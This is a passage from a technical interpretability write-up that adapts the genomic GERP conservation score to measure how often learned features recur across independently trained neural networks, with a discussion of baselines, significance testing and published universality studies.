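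They did not match latents between networks, but their result suggests which latents an untrained baseline would affect most. A latent for the token "January" could easily recur in untrained networks, while a latent for sarcasm probably would not. Each trained latent should therefore have its own baseline, for example how closely it matches its best counterpart in each of many untrained networks. Chen and Bonner have used untrained networks to study recurrence in image models.

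Extraction noise complicates the comparison between trained and untrained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents from an untrained GPT-2 did not reappear when they repeated the SAE training. Untrained networks might therefore show low recurrence because the SAE is unstable, which would exaggerate the contrast with trained networks. Recurrence in each group should be corrected for the limit set by how often latents reappear when the SAE is retrained on the same network. The random weights should also have a realistic scale. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, random networks that matched the trained model's weight statistics behaved more like the trained model than a network at its initial weights did. Keeping the trained embeddings would leave some of what the model learned in the baseline.

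### Training without the task

An untrained baseline lacks every effect of training, including those that don't depend on the task. To isolate the effect of the task, a researcher can instead train the baseline networks on the same images with randomly reassigned labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can learn completely random labels perfectly with no change to their training settings, although only by memorising the examples.

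Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the true labels, and five with randomised labels. They compared the networks' layers using canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of neurons that correlate best between two layers. In early layers, the networks with randomised labels were as similar to one another as those with true labels. In later layers, the networks with true labels were considerably more similar to one another. All the networks had the same architecture, so differences in width cannot explain this result.

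By this measure, the task contributes nothing detectable to agreement in early layers. An edge detector might recur in every network and still score zero against this baseline, because image networks seem to learn edges whatever labels they are trained on. That score is correct for measuring what the classification task adds, but not for measuring what training produces.

All five memorising networks learned the same random labels, so they still had a task in common. Morcos and colleagues found that these networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels, which suggests that the shared random labels contributed little to their similarity. Giving each network different random labels would test this directly.

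Random labels leave the structure of the images in place, and networks evidently learn from it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training captures properties of the data and can speed up later training on a new task. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) tested whether image networks, like people, tend to treat fragments of a shape as the whole, and found a weaker but still clear tendency in a network trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling can also disrupt training. Over 20 runs, *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) found that small networks with shuffled labels followed separate paths and often ended at isolated points, whereas true labels gave more connected paths. Lower recurrence under shuffled labels may therefore partly reflect a harder optimisation problem.

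The other way to remove the task is to train the networks on unrelated data, but it is hard to decide which data is unrelated. *Soft Matching Distance* found above-chance alignment of individual neurons even between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100. Both datasets consist of small photographs, so subtracting this agreement would remove genuine features of natural images along with chance matches.

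Little work of either kind seems to exist on individual features, and the approach transfers poorly to language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are part of its training text. A model trained on a very large text with shuffled targets could not memorise them all and would probably learn little more than how common each token is. Shuffling the text itself would also destroy the structure of the inputs.

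### Drawing from all low-loss solutions

A feature might also recur because the training algorithm favours certain solutions over others that would perform equally well. The ideal check would be to draw networks at random from all those with a low loss, whether or not the algorithm would tend to find them, and measure recurrence among them.

Two-layer linear networks show why this could matter. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) considers a network with output $\hat y=WUx$. Like the reorderings and rotations described earlier, replacing $W$ with $WQ$ and $U$ with $Q^{-1}U$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged, but it changes the hidden activations from $Ux$ to $Q^{-1}Ux$. Suppose the two hidden neurons track independent properties $a$ and $b$ with equal variance. In an equivalent network they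 could track $a+b$ and $a-b$, and neither would correlate above 0.71 with either neuron in the first network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also analyses how two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations.

Training can select a much narrower set of solutions. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) describes two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. The networks have infinitely many optimal solutions whose representations don't align, but stochastic gradient descent found solutions in which every layer of one network aligned perfectly with every layer of the other.

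How far this happens depends on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. Without a penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs had matching hidden-layer geometry within the chosen tolerance, however much data they were trained on. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs matched reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. But weight decay does not always select a single solution. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), small ReLU autoencoders with weight decay learned different similarity patterns from different starting points, and the patterns kept changing as training continued. Their inputs varied equally in all directions, so little in the data favoured one arrangement over another.

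The task and architecture require any feature that recurs in nearly all low-loss networks, so recurrence under this baseline is itself the closest counterpart to what GERP is meant to detect. Subtracting it from the recurrence in trained networks would leave the biases of the training algorithm. For the other baselines, the quantity of interest is usually the excess over the baseline.

Nobody appears to have made such draws for a large network, and the available work consists of theory and small models. Computing power is one obstacle. Another is that, in the linear example, $Q$ can multiply the hidden activations by any nonzero number, and an unlimited range cannot be sampled uniformly. The researcher therefore has to decide which weights are more probable. Favouring small weights, which seems natural, brings back the preference that weight decay introduces. A random walk from a trained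 network through others with the same loss would be more practical, though it might never leave the region that training selected.

### Why no baseline is a neutral rate

| Baseline | Question it answers | What could still explain a recurrence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Do the features agree on particular inputs? | Structure that even untrained networks take from the inputs |
| Random rotation | Do the networks agree on individual axes? | Any cause that makes axes agree, whether or not the task needs them |
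| Untrained networks | Does training increase recurrence? | The task, other regularities in the data, or the training algorithm |
| Shuffled labels or unrelated data | Does this task increase recurrence? | Easier optimisation, or a poor choice of unrelated data |
| Low-loss solutions | Does recurrence exceed what the task requires? | The training algorithm's preferences |

Untrained networks are the most suitable starting point for a score meant to find learned features. Shuffling the inputs would help estimate how many matches are accidental, in both the trained and the untrained comparison. Any excess recurrence in trained networks over untrained ones would still combine the effect of the task with everything else that training does.

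The baselines overlap, so adding them together would not produce a neutral rate. Two untrained networks may share a latent for "January", and two networks trained on meaningless labels may share one for the same reason. Subtracting both baselines would remove that agreement twice. The baselines also differ in what they change. Shuffling changes how inputs are paired, rotation changes the units of comparison, and the remaining methods replace the networks. GERP needs no such replacement, because its neutral sites accumulated substitutions in the same species as the sites under study.

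The closest counterpart might be a set of planted features. A researcher could add many small properties to the training data that carry no information about the correct answer, such as a faint tint on randomly chosen images, and count how often independently trained networks represent each one. The planted features would come from the same networks and training runs as the features of interest, but they would also need to match them in frequency and strength. A network can carry a conspicuous tint through its layers without using it, which would set the baseline too high. A barely visible tint would set it so low that almost any real feature would look constrained.

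## Computing a GERP-style score: a worked example

A GERP-style score for a feature requires a reference network that contains the feature, a set of other independently trained networks, a matching rule and a baseline. The version below is a proposal, and the numbers in its examples are invented unless they have a citation.

### Expected failures minus observed failures

Take feature $i$ from the reference network and look for it in $N$ other networks. Let $X_i$ be the number of networks in which it has a match, and let $q_i$ now stand for the probability of a match in any one network under the baseline. The baseline predicts $Nq_i$ matches, and the excess recurrence is

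$$E_i=X_i-Nq_i.$$

Counting failures instead of matches gives the same number. The baseline predicts $N(1-q_i)$ failures and the networks show $N-X_i$, so the difference is

$$N(1-q_i)-(N-X_i)=X_i-Nq_i.$$

If we write $n=N(1-q_i)$ for the expected failures and $r=(N-X_i)/n$ for the ratio of observed to expected failures, the score becomes $n(1-r)$, GERP's formula for rejected substitutions. It ranges from $-Nq_i$ for a feature with no matches to $n$ for a feature with a match in every network.

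Each network adds $1-q_i$ to $n$, much as each species adds a branch length in GERP. A network adds 0.9 when the baseline $q_i$ is 0.10 but only 0.4 when it is 0.60, because a match is less surprising at the higher baseline. If the baseline differs between networks, the score is the sum of $m_k-q_{ik}$ over the networks, where $m_k$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Eddy (2005) used a similar count in *A Model of the Statistical Power of Comparative Genome Sequence Analysis* to estimate how many genomes are needed to recognise conserved DNA. His model places $N$ genomes on separate branches of equal length around the target genome, counts the changes, and treats a sequence as conserved if the count is low enough. Eddy acknowledges that real mammals are not independent in this way. Networks trained from separate seeds fit his star-shaped tree better.

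### One feature, two baselines

Suppose a feature has a match in 16 of 20 other networks. If matches occur independently, the probability of at least $X$ matches under the baseline is the binomial tail,

$$P=\sum_{k=X}^{N}\binom{N}{k}q^k(1-q)^{N-k}.$$

The result depends heavily on $q$. A baseline of 0.10 might come from shuffling the inputs, and one of 0.60 from untrained networks.

| | $q=0.10$ | $q=0.60$ |
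|---|---|---|
| Expected matches | 2 | 12 |
| Excess recurrence | 14 | 4 |
| Expected failures, $n$ | 18 | 8 |
| Observed failures | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio, $r$ | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Probability of 16 or more matches | 3 in 10 trillion | 0.05 |

The same 16 matches are overwhelming evidence that the agreement is not accidental, but only borderline evidence that training increased it.

### Testing a whole dictionary

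A dictionary of 16,384 latents needs a stricter threshold than 5%, because about 800 latents would pass a 5% test even if none recurred more than the baseline predicts. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 3 in a million. With $q=0.10$, a feature needs matches in at least 11 of 20 networks to pass. With $q=0.60$, even a feature with a match in all 20 fails, because the probability of that under the baseline is $0.6^{20}$, or about 4 in 100,000. Such a feature could pass only if there were at least 25 networks.

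The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Gröger and colleagues applied across their 204 model pairs, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false finds among the accepted features to 5%, instead of limiting the chance of any false find. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$th p-value is at most $0.05j/m$, and accepts the first $j$ features. With $q=0.60$, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 features with 20 matches. If 12 features have 20 matches, about 5% of them should be accidental, so the procedure accepts all 12.

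| Matches out of 20 | Probability at $q=0.60$ of at least this many | Features with at least this many needed for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00004 | 12 |
| 19 | 0.0005 | 172 |
| 18 | 0.0036 | 1,184 |
| 17 | 0.016 | 5,231 |
| 16 | 0.051 | More than the dictionary contains |

### How many networks the test needs

Requiring a match in every network would miss many real cases. Eddy raised the same objection to an earlier model by Cooper and colleagues, in which conserved sites never change. Under that rule, adding genomes makes it more likely that a truly conserved site is rejected for a single change. In Eddy's model, about 17 genomes as distant as the mouse are enough to find sites that never change, with a false-positive rate of 0.006. Finding half of the sites that change at a fifth of the neutral rate takes 25 genomes. Finding 99% of those sites with a false-positive rate of 1 in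 10,000 takes about 120 genomes.

A similar calculation for features shows that a higher baseline requires many more networks. Suppose a recurring feature has a 90% chance of a match in each network, because extraction sometimes misses it. With $q=0.10$, six networks give it a better than even chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold, but with $q=0.60$ it needs 46.

Eddy found that the number of genomes needed to detect a conserved sequence is inversely proportional to its length, since every position adds evidence. Similarly, scoring two latents together would halve the number of networks needed if their matches were independent. But latents in a group probably tend to lack matches in the same networks, for example when one SAE divides their shared subspace differently, so the reduction would be smaller.

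### Estimating the baseline for each feature

A single baseline for the whole dictionary would favour features that recur easily for uninteresting reasons. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on infrequent tokens and content words. The study measured predictions rather than features, but features that respond to common words may well recur more easily too.

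Layers may also differ, as regions of the genome do. Davydov and colleagues found that chromosome X was the only human chromosome with a positive average GERP++ score, possibly because it mutates more slowly. But the share of its bases in constrained elements was not unusually high, because GERP++ compares each element with its own region.

To estimate $q_i$ from untrained networks, a researcher could proceed as follows:

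1. Train SAEs on a set of untrained networks, with the same dictionary size, text and training settings as for the trained ones.
2. Treat each untrained latent as a reference feature, and count its matches in $N$ other untrained networks under the same matching rule.
3. For each trained latent, select the $K$ untrained latents from the same layer whose activation frequency is closest.
4. Pool their counts, $X_1,\dots,X_K$, into
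$$\hat q_i=\frac{1+\sum_j X_j}{2+KN}.$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero, because an estimate of zero would make even a single match look impossible under the baseline. GERP++ similarly guards against zeros by adding a small constant to every possible score in its table of neutral scores.

An error in $q$ changes the score by $N$ times as much in the opposite direction. With 20 networks, overestimating $q$ by 0.05 lowers the score of every feature that shares the baseline by 1. If the true baseline in the example is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the score rises from 4 to 5 and the tail probability falls from 0.05 to 0.02. If it is 0.65, the score falls to 3 and the tail probability rises to 0.12. At $q=0.10$, an error of this size hardly matters because the tail probability stays below one in a billion.

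With 200 baseline latents and 20 networks, the standard error of $\hat q$ would be below 0.01 if all the comparisons were independent. Choosing a different baseline can change $q$ far more, from 0.10 to 0.60.

### Correcting for the stability ceiling

A feature's match rate also depends on its stability ceiling, $s_i$, the share of repeated extractions on the reference network that recover it. Let $h_i$ be the share of other networks that have the feature for some reason beyond the baseline. If the ceiling is the same in every network, the expected match rate is

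$$\frac{X_i}{N}\approx h_is_i+(1-h_i)q_i,$$

which rearranges to

$$h_i\approx\frac{X_i/N-q_i}{s_i-q_i}=\frac{E_i}{N(s_i-q_i)}.$$

The denominator on the right is the largest excess we should expect. When $q_i$ is zero, the formula reduces to the match rate divided by the ceiling. The formula has the same form as the calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues, with the ceiling in place of a perfect score. In the example, a ceiling of 0.85 gives a corrected recurrence of 0.93 with $q=0.10$ and 0.80 with $q=0.60$.

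The correction changes the estimate but not the binomial tail, so it cannot make weak evidence strong. It also fails when the ceiling is close to the baseline. A ceiling of 0.65 with $q=0.60$ gives a corrected recurrence of 4, which is impossible for a share, so such features are better left unscored.

Large dictionaries may contain many latents that don't match between seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of latents matched in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096, and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents per token, so size may not explain the whole drop.

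The baseline also needs a correction if extraction is less reliable on untrained networks. Suppose untrained latents match 30% of the time between networks, but reappear in only 50% of repeated extractions from the same network. If extraction were as reliable as on the trained network, where the ceiling is 0.85, the match rate would be about $0.30\times0.85/0.50=0.51$. Using the uncorrected 0.30 would raise the score in the example from 5.8 to 10.

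### When the matches are correlated

The binomial tail treats each network as an independent trial with the same known match probability. But all $N$ comparisons use the same reference latent, and if the reference SAE has split a feature oddly, that latent may fail to match in every network. Networks trained on the same documents may also learn the same accidental patterns, and baseline latents of similar frequency differ in how easily they match. These effects spread the counts more widely than the binomial formula assumes, so very high counts arise by chance more often than it predicts.

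The beta-binomial distribution allows for the extra spread by letting the match probability vary from feature to feature. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives the variance of the count as

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=Nq(1-q)\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes in any two networks. With 20 networks, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the variance 2.9 times as large. The effect on the tail is much greater.

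| Result | Baseline | Tail if independent | Tail if $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20 | 0.10 | 3 in 10 trillion | 1 in 8,600 |
| At least 16 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |

With this correlation, 16 matches no longer pass the Bonferroni threshold, even at $q=0.10$. At $q=0.60$, a feature that recurs in every network would need about 220 networks to pass, instead of 25.

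Medical statisticians know this problem well. Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, cite a simulation in which tests that ignored the extra spread gave false positives 44% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also give a way to estimate $\rho$. Let $v$ be the average squared difference between the baseline latents' match rates and their mean, $\hat q$. Then

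$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{Nv}{\hat q(1-\hat q)}-1\right).$$

With $\hat q=0.10$ and 20 networks, independent matches would give $v=0.0045$. A value of 0.013 would imply a correlation of about 0.1. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* applies the same distribution to control groups from past toxicology experiments, which serve much the same purpose as the baseline latents here.

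Another option is to compare $X_i$ directly with the counts of $B$ baseline latents, without assuming a distribution. The p-value is then one plus the number of baseline counts at least as high, divided by $B+1$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 comparisons are enough for a single test at the 5% level. But to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 latents, $B$ must be at least 327,679. Twenty untrained networks with 16,384 latents each would supply just enough, but only a fraction of those latents would have the right layer and frequency.

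Features in one dictionary are not independent of each other either, which matters when testing whether one kind, such as grammatical features, recurs more than others. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) faced a similar problem with attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens. Heads in the same layer share inputs, so treating each as separate evidence exaggerates significance. The study therefore shuffled the heads' labels within each layer 10,000 times and compared the observed difference with the differences these shuffles produced. A test of grammatical features could shuffle feature labels in the same way.

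### Counting matches or averaging similarity

Counting matches ignores how close each match is. The alternative is to average the feature's best correlation in each network and subtract a baseline average, as Gurnee and colleagues do to compute excess correlation. In the following example, a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7.

| Feature | Best correlation in each of five networks | Matches | Average |
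|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72, 0.71, 0.73, 0.70, 0.71 | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.69, 0.68, 0.69, 0.69, 0.68 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.24, 0.23 | 3 | 0.69 |

The average describes A and B better than the count does, because they are nearly the same and the count puts them at opposite extremes. The count describes C better. C looks like a feature that three networks have and two lack, but the average gives it the same score as B, even though every network has only a rough counterpart of B.

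Averaging over a whole dictionary loses even more information. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent SAE features are between runs. They propose a mean correlation between pairs of dictionaries and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. A mean of 0.80 could mean that every latent matches fairly well, or that most match almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all.

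The tail of an averaged score's distribution has no simple formula, so the p-value has to come from baseline features. It depends only on how the feature ranks among them. Gröger and colleagues note that an increasing transformation of the score, such as squaring a positive one, therefore leaves the p-value unchanged but changes the size of the calibrated score. The count is closer to GERP than the average is, and easier to test. Reporting the individual correlations beside it would show which features' counts depend on the threshold.

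### Public collections of repeated training runs

Few research groups can afford to train dozens of language models, but several have released repeated runs. Assuming independence, the table shows the highest baseline, rounded down, at which a feature matched in every other network would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 latents.

| Collection | Runs of each model | Other networks, $N$ | Highest baseline |
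|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 24 | 0.58 |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes | 9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 replications | 5 at each of two sizes | 4 | 0.04 |

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Using one as the reference leaves 24, one short of the 25 needed at $q=0.60$. Testing 8,192 latents instead of 16,384 would make 24 enough. Features that match 90% of the time require 46 networks, which would take 22 more training runs. Each of the original runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Sellam and colleagues also provide a bootstrap method that repeatedly resamples both the training runs and the test examples. Researchers could adapt it to put a confidence interval around an average recurrence score.

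The GPT-2 replications from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) are five small and five medium models, each with more than 600 checkpoints. Each model can be compared with only four others of its size, which is too few even at $q=0.10$, because four matches out of four have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

*PolyPythias* covers models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The training runs vary both the starting weights and the way documents are combined into training sequences, which should reduce agreement caused by a shared data order. At $q=0.10$, a feature passes if it has matches in seven of the nine other networks. Two of the ten largest models had sudden loss spikes and unusual accuracy on standard tests. Excluding them would leave only seven other networks for comparison at that size.

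Pooling all five sizes would give 49 other networks, enough even at $q=0.60$ if their matches were independent, but each size would need its own baseline. Pooling would also lower the scores of features that the smallest models cannot learn.

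## What has been measured across independently trained networks

Nobody seems to have computed the full score on real networks, but several studies have measured how consistently neurons, dimensions of activation space or attention heads recur across training runs. Most also tested whether the features that recur most are important. Their results differ, partly because they define importance differently.

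### How much recurs

The excess correlation in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* seems to be the first score for individual neurons that subtracts a chance level. Let $M$ be the set of other networks, $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ the correlation between neuron $i$ of the reference network and neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ its correlation with the $j$th random mixture of neurons in network $m$. Then

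$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five seeds each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies takes almost 10 billion correlations. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, which gave 4.16% of the neurons in GPT2-small, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 1.23% in GPT2-medium (although their count for GPT2-medium implies 1.27%). They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is not much larger than GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters.

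Neurons that have a match in one other network usually have one in the rest. For each neuron, the researchers found its best correlation in each of the four other networks, then took the difference between the highest and lowest of those four values. The difference averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. Counting the networks in which a neuron's best correlation exceeds a threshold would therefore usually give four or zero. Few real neurons seem to resemble the invented feature C, which three networks had and two lacked.

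A search for single neurons misses any feature that networks spread over many neurons. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, avoided this problem by splitting each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component $d$, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its value on an image from all the activations of another network. They then measured the accuracy $r_{d,k}$ of the prediction from network $k$ on images left out of the fitting. The score is the average over $m$ other networks:

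$$U_d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}r_{d,k}.$$

The regression can use any weighted mixture of neurons, so rotating the other network has little effect on the score. The held-out images partly serve as a baseline, since a regression that has only fitted noise should score close to zero on new images.

The main set was 20 ResNet-18 image networks with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Across 36,596 components, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, with a dense cluster near 0 and a small group near 1. The pattern was similar for 19 networks with different architectures and for nine networks with one architecture but different training tasks. It also appeared at every depth sampled. Most components are therefore specific to their own network, even when any linear mixture counts as a match.

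This result weights every component equally, however much the activations vary along it. A few shared components could still account for much of a layer's activity. This may be why the same networks often score as quite similar on measures such as CKA, which give the most weight to high-variance directions. Chen and Bonner also point out that some idiosyncratic components may be left over from the random starting weights. One could test this by trying to predict each of them from the same network's activations before training. Those that can be predicted would be a plausible counterpart to neutral sites, because training would have had little effect on them.

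Mahner and colleagues compared a much more varied set of 162 vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers trained on many tasks and data sets. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects and computed the similarity of every pair of images from the distance between their activations in the model's second-to-last layer. They then approximated the table of similarities by $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ is a nonnegative matrix with one row per image and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, show how strongly each image belongs to it. One dimension might have high loadings for animals and another for red things.

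All models saw the same images, so the columns are directly comparable. The Hungarian algorithm paired the 50 dimensions of each model with the 50 of every other. If $w_{m,k}$ is dimension $k$ of model $m$ and $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$, the uncorrected score is

$$\frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big).$$

Loadings are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions have a positive cosine. Suppose two unrelated dimensions each give the same loading to a random half of the images and zero to the rest. Their cosine is about 0.5, and the square of that is about 0.25. If each has nonzero loadings on one image in a hundred instead, the square is about 0.0001. Without a correction, broad dimensions would seem to recur more than narrow ones, so the researchers calibrated the scores by shuffling the images.

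The 8,100 corrected scores range from 0.0003 to 0.54, and the median stability ceiling is 0.84. Most models seem to combine common and rare dimensions, as 80% have at least one in the top quarter of all scores and one in the bottom quarter. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used random samples of 32 models (a rank correlation of 0.97), and it stayed fairly similar when they left out whole families of models (0.83) or used photographs of cluttered scenes (0.81). About 30 networks may therefore be enough to rank dimensions, though testing each dimension against a high baseline would take more networks.

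However, the score depends on which networks are in the collection. At least 64 of the 162 models learned to classify images from ImageNet-1K. Twenty-five networks trained on one shared data set for tasks such as removing noise or estimating depth had low scores. Averages for groups of these tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Of these 25, the networks trained to recognise objects and scenes scored highest. A dimension that is useful for removing noise may score low because few other models in the collection perform tasks that require it. GERP similarly misses sites that are functional only in primates.

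### Attention heads

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, which determine how much information the token takes from each. These weights form a table with one row and one column per token. If two networks process the same prompt with the same tokenizer, their tables have the same layout, so their heads can be compared without rotating them first.

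Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to compare models trained from different seeds. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small transformer configurations and five copies of each of two configurations of GPT2-small. Let $A_i(p)$ be the attention table of head $i$ on prompt $p$, written as one long vector. With $N$ copies and 100 prompts, the head's stability is

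$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j\,\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\big(A_i(p),A_j^{(n)}(p)\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$.

Stability was high in the early and late layers and lower in between. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

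Some of this pattern may come from the lack of a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so quite different heads can score well above zero. Consider one head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, and another that always attends to the token just before (the first token can attend only to itself). On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{n}}.$$

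This gives 0.68 for five tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the arithmetic alone would produce some of the fall. They also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers do. A head with a common pattern can have a close match almost anywhere, so its high stability may be weak evidence that a particular feature recurs. Subtracting the average similarity to heads in the same layer of the other network would help to distinguish a recurring feature from a common pattern.

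The study also reports that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. But it used CKA for the residual stream and cosine for the heads, so the scores are on different scales. Ordinary linear CKA can also be high for unrelated noise. With 512 dimensions and 100 inputs, the approximate formula gives 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a different version of CKA on real activations, so their chance level could be much lower, but they did not subtract a chance level from their scores.

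In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) traced 1-back attention heads, which attend mainly to the previous token, through training. He used nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, released by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) in *PolyPythias*. A head's score on a sentence is the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the token just before it.

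Trott measured 1-back attention in every head on English stories at 16 points in training and took the highest score in each network. In most networks, this score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The location of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, so a matching rule that only compares heads in the same layer would miss some matches.

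The high correlations are easy to overinterpret, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. With 16 checkpoints, two curves that each make a single jump about two thirds of the way along still correlate at 0.86 when their jumps are one checkpoint apart. The curves for different sizes may therefore agree only slightly better than two such curves would. Trott also cites evidence that several other specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens. The 1-back curve in one seed might therefore correlate nearly as well with the curve for another type of head in a second seed as with the second seed's 1-back curve. The correlation between different types of head would be a baseline for the correlation between 1-back curves.

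Trott found that larger models develop 1-back attention earlier and reach a higher peak. The higher peak could come at least partly from taking the maximum over more heads, since Pythia-14M has only 24 and the larger models have many more.

### What untrained networks share

Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis on 20 ResNet-18 networks with random weights, using the same seeds as the trained networks. These networks also shared some components, and their scores covered a wide range. Chen and Bonner attribute this to regularities in natural images that survive random filters.

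Mahner and colleagues, however, report that untrained networks scored close to zero, as did random noise and raw image pixels. Chen and Bonner tested whether untrained networks resemble one another. Mahner and colleagues instead scored networks against a collection of trained models, so their low values seem to show that a dimension from an untrained network seldom appears in trained ones. Untrained networks could resemble one another closely and still score near zero on that test. The matching rules differ too, because a regression can combine many neurons, while one-to-one assignment needs a single similar dimension.

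Neither study subtracts an untrained baseline from the score of each trained feature. The regression method could supply one with little extra work. For each component of a trained network, one would take its average predictability from the other 19 trained networks and subtract its average predictability from the 20 untrained ones. In an invented example, a component that responds to overall brightness might score 0.95 from trained networks and 0.90 from untrained ones, leaving an excess of 0.05. One that responds to animals might score 0.80 and 0.20, leaving 0.60. Subtracting the baseline would therefore rank the animal component higher, even though its raw score is lower.

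### Which features recur

The universal neurons in GPT-2 often have simple descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variation a label explains. The most common kind is active on one word or part of a word. They also found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, which respond to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons track the previous token or the position in the text, and some respond to negation, plurals, medical writing or places in Canada.

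These neurons are also active on fewer tokens than others in their layer and occasionally reach very high values, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons look more like a bell curve. The baseline may exaggerate this contrast, because random mixtures are probably as lenient a comparison for rarely active neurons as for sparse SAE latents. A rarely active neuron could therefore have a high excess even if its best match was no closer than that of a more frequently active neuron. Comparing the raw correlations of rarely and frequently active neurons would show how large this effect is.

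Many universal neurons are also near-duplicates of one another, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The percentages therefore overstate how many different features recur.

Some patterns recur at the level of whole layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as years, and neurons that lower it. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, the neurons that raise the probability became more common after about the middle layer, and those that lower it outnumbered them in the last layers. This comparison does not require matching individual neurons across models, so it avoids the errors that matching introduces.

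In the vision models, recurring dimensions were far easier to interpret than rare ones. Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative dimensions and asked people whether the 64 images with the highest loadings on each shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. Participants chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions in the lowest range of recurrence and for 4% in the highest. In the highest range, 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. The share with only a visual similarity was about the same across all ranges.

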